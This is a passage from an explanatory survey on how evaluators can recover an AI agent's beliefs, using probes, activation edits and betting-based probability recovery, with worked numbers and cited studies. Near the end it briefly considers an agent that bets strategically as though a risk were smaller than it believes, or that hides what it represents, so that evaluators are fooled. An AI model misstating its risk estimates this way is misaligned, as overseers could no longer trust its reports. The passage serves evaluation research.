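
The rise in entropy may simply reflect a less accurate probe instead of a less certain agent. In new states, the position probe was exactly right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and only 13.1% after. The share of its answers within one square of the true position fell from 95.5% to 60.8%. By the end of its reasoning, the model is about to write a move and can still attend to the grid in the prompt, so it may not need to encode its position at the tokens the probe reads.

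A probe can also fail to detect information that a network uses. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small network with a nonlinear output layer on an arithmetic task. The output layer was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the same activations was about 20% accurate.

A worse probe could also explain the smaller belief-action gap. Suppose an agent can be at one of two positions. Moving up is worth 1 at the first and 0 at the second, and moving right is worth 0 at the first and 1 at the second. The agent is at the first position but moves right. A probe that correctly identifies the position with certainty gives R = 1 and I = 0. A probe that gives each position a probability of 0.5 assigns both moves the same expected value, so R = 0 and I = 0.5. The agent and its move are the same, but the belief-action gap has disappeared, the regret has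 halved and the value of knowing the state has risen. Okcu and colleagues' averages changed in the same directions.

The gap also shrank in the 2,465 moves where every probe's top answer was correct both before and after reasoning. But a probe's top answer can stay correct while its probability spreads more widely, and entropy rose in these cases too. Another difficulty is that the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves in new states before reasoning, compared with 45.2% after. Guessing among the four moves would be right 25% of the time.

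The researchers also asked the model about its surroundings, for example whether there was a wall to its left. They compared its answers before and after the point in the reasoning where its preferred move stopped changing. The entropy of these answers fell slightly, from 0.392 to 0.336 bits, while their accuracy stayed near 83%. The probes, by contrast, showed uncertainty rising. The two measures cover different facts and different stretches of reasoning, and neither is clearly the agent's own uncertainty.

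The agent's reports did not always guide its moves. In three cases, it walked into a wall but correctly answered that the way was blocked. When its preferred move changed during reasoning, the accuracy of its reports changed at the same moment in only 14 of 682 cases.

When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the agent's reasoning saying that its second choice was the correct move, the agent switched to that move in every case where it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was 0.95 or more, it switched 62.5% of the time. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

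Editing the activations had much less effect. A probe on the last dozen tokens of reasoning predicted how decided the agent was with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases.

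Okcu and colleagues point out that they tried only certain layers and kinds of edit, so these failures don't rule out that the agent uses the activations. The edits also targeted the choice of move rather than the decoded beliefs, so the experiment did not test whether the agent acts on the position the probes decode. An evaluator could test this by editing the activations so that the decoded position has a wall on its right, then checking whether the agent stops moving right. The edit might have to cover many tokens, because the agent could otherwise recover its true position from the grid in the prompt.

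## Recovering outcome probabilities from an agent's choices

An evaluator can estimate an agent's probabilities without reading its activations, by offering it bets and recording which ones it takes. This method uses no labels from real outcomes, so the probabilities cannot come from such labels, as the wet-road probe's crash rates did. But choices also depend on the agent's goals. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the destination. A drone with a correct map and a harmful goal could do the same.

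### Reading beliefs from bets

Suppose a ticket gives its holder 100 points if a command fails and nothing otherwise. An agent that assigns failure a probability of 0.3 and cares only about its average score will value the ticket at 30 points. A more cautious agent that assigns the same probability might value x points at √x. It will prefer c guaranteed points to the ticket when √c exceeds 0.3 × √100 = 3, so when c exceeds 9. An evaluator who ignored the agent's caution would conclude that it assigns failure a probability of 0.09.

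Offering the same prize on both sides removes this problem. Let the agent choose between the ticket and a lottery that pays 100 points with a known probability q. If p is its probability of failure and u is the value it places on points, it prefers the ticket when

p u(100) + (1 − p) u(0) > q u(100) + (1 − q) u(0).

This reduces to p > q for any agent that would rather have 100 points than none. The evaluator raises q until the agent switches to the lottery, and the value of q at the switch equals p.

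*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) traces the general form of this idea to Savage, who proved that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it maximised expected utility under a unique set of beliefs. But current AI systems do not obey the axioms, and it may be possible to fit beliefs even to a random policy that has learnt nothing. Richens and colleagues therefore start from how well the agent achieves goals, which an evaluator can measure.

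### Either-or goals

Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state and can eventually get from any state to any other. It receives a goal as an input and chooses its actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a state and then taking an action, or a choice among several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

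P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds),

where δ is the failure rate. With δ = 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as possible.

To estimate the probability p that an action has a particular result in a particular state, the evaluator sets a goal that involves trying the action N times and returning to the same state after each try. The agent can achieve the goal either by making one opening move and then getting the result at most k times, or by making a different opening move and then getting it more than k times. The tries are the same either way, so the opening move is a bet on whether the result will occur more than k times. The evaluator repeats this with larger and larger k and records k*, the smallest k at which the agent bets on "at most k". The evaluator needs only the opening move, so the agent doesn't have to carry out the tries.

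Richens and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Since N tries make a goal of depth 2N + 1, the limit can also be written as √(p(1 − p)/(N(1 − δ))). It shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

### A switch at 30 in 100

Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and the goal involves 100 tries. The binomial distribution gives the chance of winning each bet.

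| k | At most k times | More than k times | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.377 | 0.623 | More than 28 |
| 29 | 0.462 | 0.538 | More than 29 |
| 30 | 0.549 | 0.451 | At most 30 |
| 31 | 0.633 | 0.367 | At most 31 |

An optimal agent switches at k* = 30. The published algorithm estimates p as

(k* − ½)/N = 29.5/100 = 0.295,

while the proof of the error limit uses k*/N = 0.30. The simpler formula is slightly better here. An optimal agent switches at 30 whenever p lies between about 0.296 and 0.306, so 0.295 falls just outside the possible range.

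A less reliable agent may switch at a slightly different point. Even with a failure rate of 0.5, it must switch somewhere between 28 and 32, because betting on "more than 32" or "at most 27" would succeed less than half as often as the opposite bet.

The method is much weaker for rare harms. For p = 0.01, 100 tries and an optimal agent, the error limit is 0.00995, almost as large as the probability. The published algorithm starts at k = 1, where "at most 1" is the better bet for every probability up to about 1.7%. It would therefore give an estimate of 0.005 for both a harmless action and one with a 1.6% risk.

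### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must achieve in a single step, its policy can't be used to bound any transition probability. Such an agent only has to choose the action most likely to reach the desired state, however likely that is. For example, if every action has the same chance of reaching it, any choice is optimal, whether that chance is 1% or 99%.

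This result assumes that the evaluator knows none of the probabilities in advance. If the evaluator can use a lottery with known odds for comparison, the ticket bet can still work on a one-step agent.

### True probabilities or the agent's own

The theorem recovers the environment's true probabilities because it assumes that the agent actually succeeds. To recover the agent's own estimates, Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model of the environment. The same algorithm then returns the probabilities in that model, whether or not they are correct.

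The introduction's language model, which puts its chance of winning at 0.35 when the true chance is 0.2, shows the difference. Over 100 games, it would switch from betting on more than k wins to betting on k or fewer at k = 35. At k = 27, it would therefore bet on more than 27 wins, which happens only 3% of the time. We can infer the model's estimate from where it switches, but we need the results of its bets to see that the estimate is wrong.

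### Experiments on planning agents

Richens and colleagues tested the approach in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learnt a model from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration and planned with it, but the recovery algorithm was given only their choices. It used a simplified form of the question, in which the agent bets on either getting the result several times in a row or missing it several times in a row. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities, over ten agents for each amount of experience.

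| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Beyond a depth of 100, longer goals barely reduced the error, but more experience did reduce it. This would make sense if the algorithm recovered the agents' models almost exactly and the remaining error came from inaccuracies in those models.

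The average error was low even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's condition. But every agent planned with an explicit model, so the experiments do not show that the method works on a network that learnt to act without one.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose their actions at random. The failure rate must be below ½, because an agent that tosses a fair coin to pick its bet can succeed at least half as often as possible while revealing nothing. The evaluator now needs to know how often the agent makes each bet, and looks for the k at which the more frequent bet changes. For N tries, the error is at most

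√(2p(1 − p)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

With p = 0.3, 100 tries and δ = 0.1, this is 0.074, compared with 0.048 for a deterministic agent.

The extended theorem also holds in partly hidden environments. An agent that cannot tell which state it is in can move at random until it has made the required tries, so it needs knowledge only for its opening bet. However, the theorem's goals refer to true states, which the agent may be unable to observe. If they referred to observations instead, recovery could fail. For example, when all states look alike, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

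The recovered probabilities also differ from a belief state. In the earlier example of deleting a folder, they would include the 80% chance of losing data if the folder is the only copy, but not the agent's 10% belief that it is the only copy.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original goals list every order in which a result can occur exactly 30 times in 100 tries as a separate way to succeed, and there are about 3 × 10²⁵ such orders. A simpler goal might let the agent choose between two options, a success on the next try or several misses in a row. If p = 0.3, three misses in a row have a probability of 0.343 and four have a probability of 0.240. An optimal agent therefore prefers three misses to one success, but prefers one success to four misses. Those two choices imply that p is between 0.276 and 0.318.

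### Agents that are competent only at some goals

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no imperfect agent can keep a fixed failure rate at every depth. If an agent achieves some goal at 95% of the best possible rate, it will achieve 20 repetitions of that goal at only 36% of the best possible rate. They prove this for deterministic agents that consider only the current state and the goal.

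They therefore test one transition at a time, meaning one result of one action in one state. Their questions set "exactly r times" against "exactly r + 1 times". For a transition that passes the test, the error is at most

1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

With p = 0.3, 100 tries and δ = 0.01, this limit is 0.007, while the limit from Richens and colleagues is 0.046. The advantage disappears for less reliable agents and long goals, because the last term does not shrink with more tries. At δ = 0.1, the limit from Richens and colleagues is lower beyond about 300 tries.

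The test requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it. A transition passes only if that probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices, so a low error among the transitions that pass is partly a result of how the test selects them. In a random environment with 20 states and 100 tries, 7.3% of the tested transitions passed with δ = 0.01, and 29.2% passed with δ = 0.1. In an Atari-based environment with δ = 0.01, the average error rose from 0.028 at a horizon of 10 to 0.053 at a horizon of 100, although the formula's limit at that horizon is below 0.02.

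Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly at a goal, one can construct a wrong model of the environment under which the same behaviour looks competent. In such cases, behaviour alone cannot show whether the agent is planning well with a wrong model or badly with a correct one.

### What can distort the bets

Attitudes to risk do not affect the either-or goals, because both bets lead to the same success. Other preferences can still distort the estimate, but much less over repeated tries than in a single bet. Suppose the outcome is a loss of data, with p = 0.3, and the agent values a win that comes from many data losses half as much as one that comes from few. Over 100 tries, it would switch at 28 instead of 30, which lowers the estimate from 0.295 to 0.275. In a single bet against a lottery, the same agent would switch at q = 0.15.

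But repeated tries can hide an agent's uncertainty. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 92% chance that deleting a certain folder never loses data and an 8% chance that it always does. If each of 100 tries uses a fresh copy of that folder, the agent assigns probability 0.92 to seeing no losses. It will bet on "at most k" every time, and the estimate will be close to zero. Comparing a bet on a single try with a lottery would recover the 8%.

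Many agents cannot take such bets. A typical chess network has no input for a goal, and a language model that accepts goals in words may still handle a bet on 100 deletions badly because it is so unusual. Two-option goals are easier, and the evaluator can first check that the agent bets sensibly on dice. The theorem also requires a way back from every state, which irreversible harm rules out. A test server that restores the folder after each try would provide that way back.

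An agent may also bet strategically, as though a risk were smaller than it believes. If the evaluator can carry out the tries, deliberately bad bets will show up as failures. Otherwise, the evaluator cannot distinguish an agent that consistently bets as if the risk were 1% from one that believes it is 1%. The theorems do not cover this case, because they assume that the agent pursues the goal it receives.

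A probability can be recoverable from an agent's policy even if the network does not store it in any readable form. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes the probabilities, and leave open whether the agent uses them to plan or knows them in any deeper sense. A table listing the right bet for each k would switch bets at k = 30 without containing the number 0.3. For an agent that can handle every goal, such a table would be impossibly large, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A compact network would more plausibly compute its bets from a shared estimate. But the proof uses only about one goal per value of k, which is few enough to memorise. Even a shared estimate might exist only while the network is choosing a bet, in which case a probe applied during its ordinary tasks would not find it.

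### Checking a probe against bets

To check a probe that estimates the risk of data loss, an evaluator could record the probe's output for 50 folders just before the agent deletes them. In a separate copy of each session, the agent would choose between a reward it receives only if the deletion is safe and a lottery that gives the same reward with probability q. If the agent switches to the lottery when q rises to 0.92, this implies that it assigns an 8% probability to data loss, which the evaluator can compare with the probe's output. If the agent's answers vary, the evaluator should repeat each question and find the q at which the agent chooses the lottery half the time.

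As with the faulty road sign, some folders should include misleading information, such as a false note that no backup exists. The table shows how to interpret four patterns, with the true risk taken from the rollouts.

| Probe | Bets | Rollouts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 8% | Both methods are accurate, but perhaps for unrelated reasons |
| 8% | 8% | 1% | The probe has found the agent's own mistaken estimate |
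| 8% | 1% | 8% | The probe learnt the risk from its labels, or the agent ignores or hides what it represents |
| 1% | 8% | 8% | The agent works out the risk when it has to bet, but the probe does not detect it |

The best evidence for the probe is a case where it and the agent's bets give the same wrong probability. When the probe gives 8% and the bets imply 1%, the evaluator can use the earlier controls to check whether simple features of the folder predict data loss as well as the probe does. They can also repeat the earlier edit of the decoded risk, from 1% to 8%, while the agent considers the bet. If the agent's bets depend on that quantity, its switch point should move from q = 0.99 to q = 0.92.
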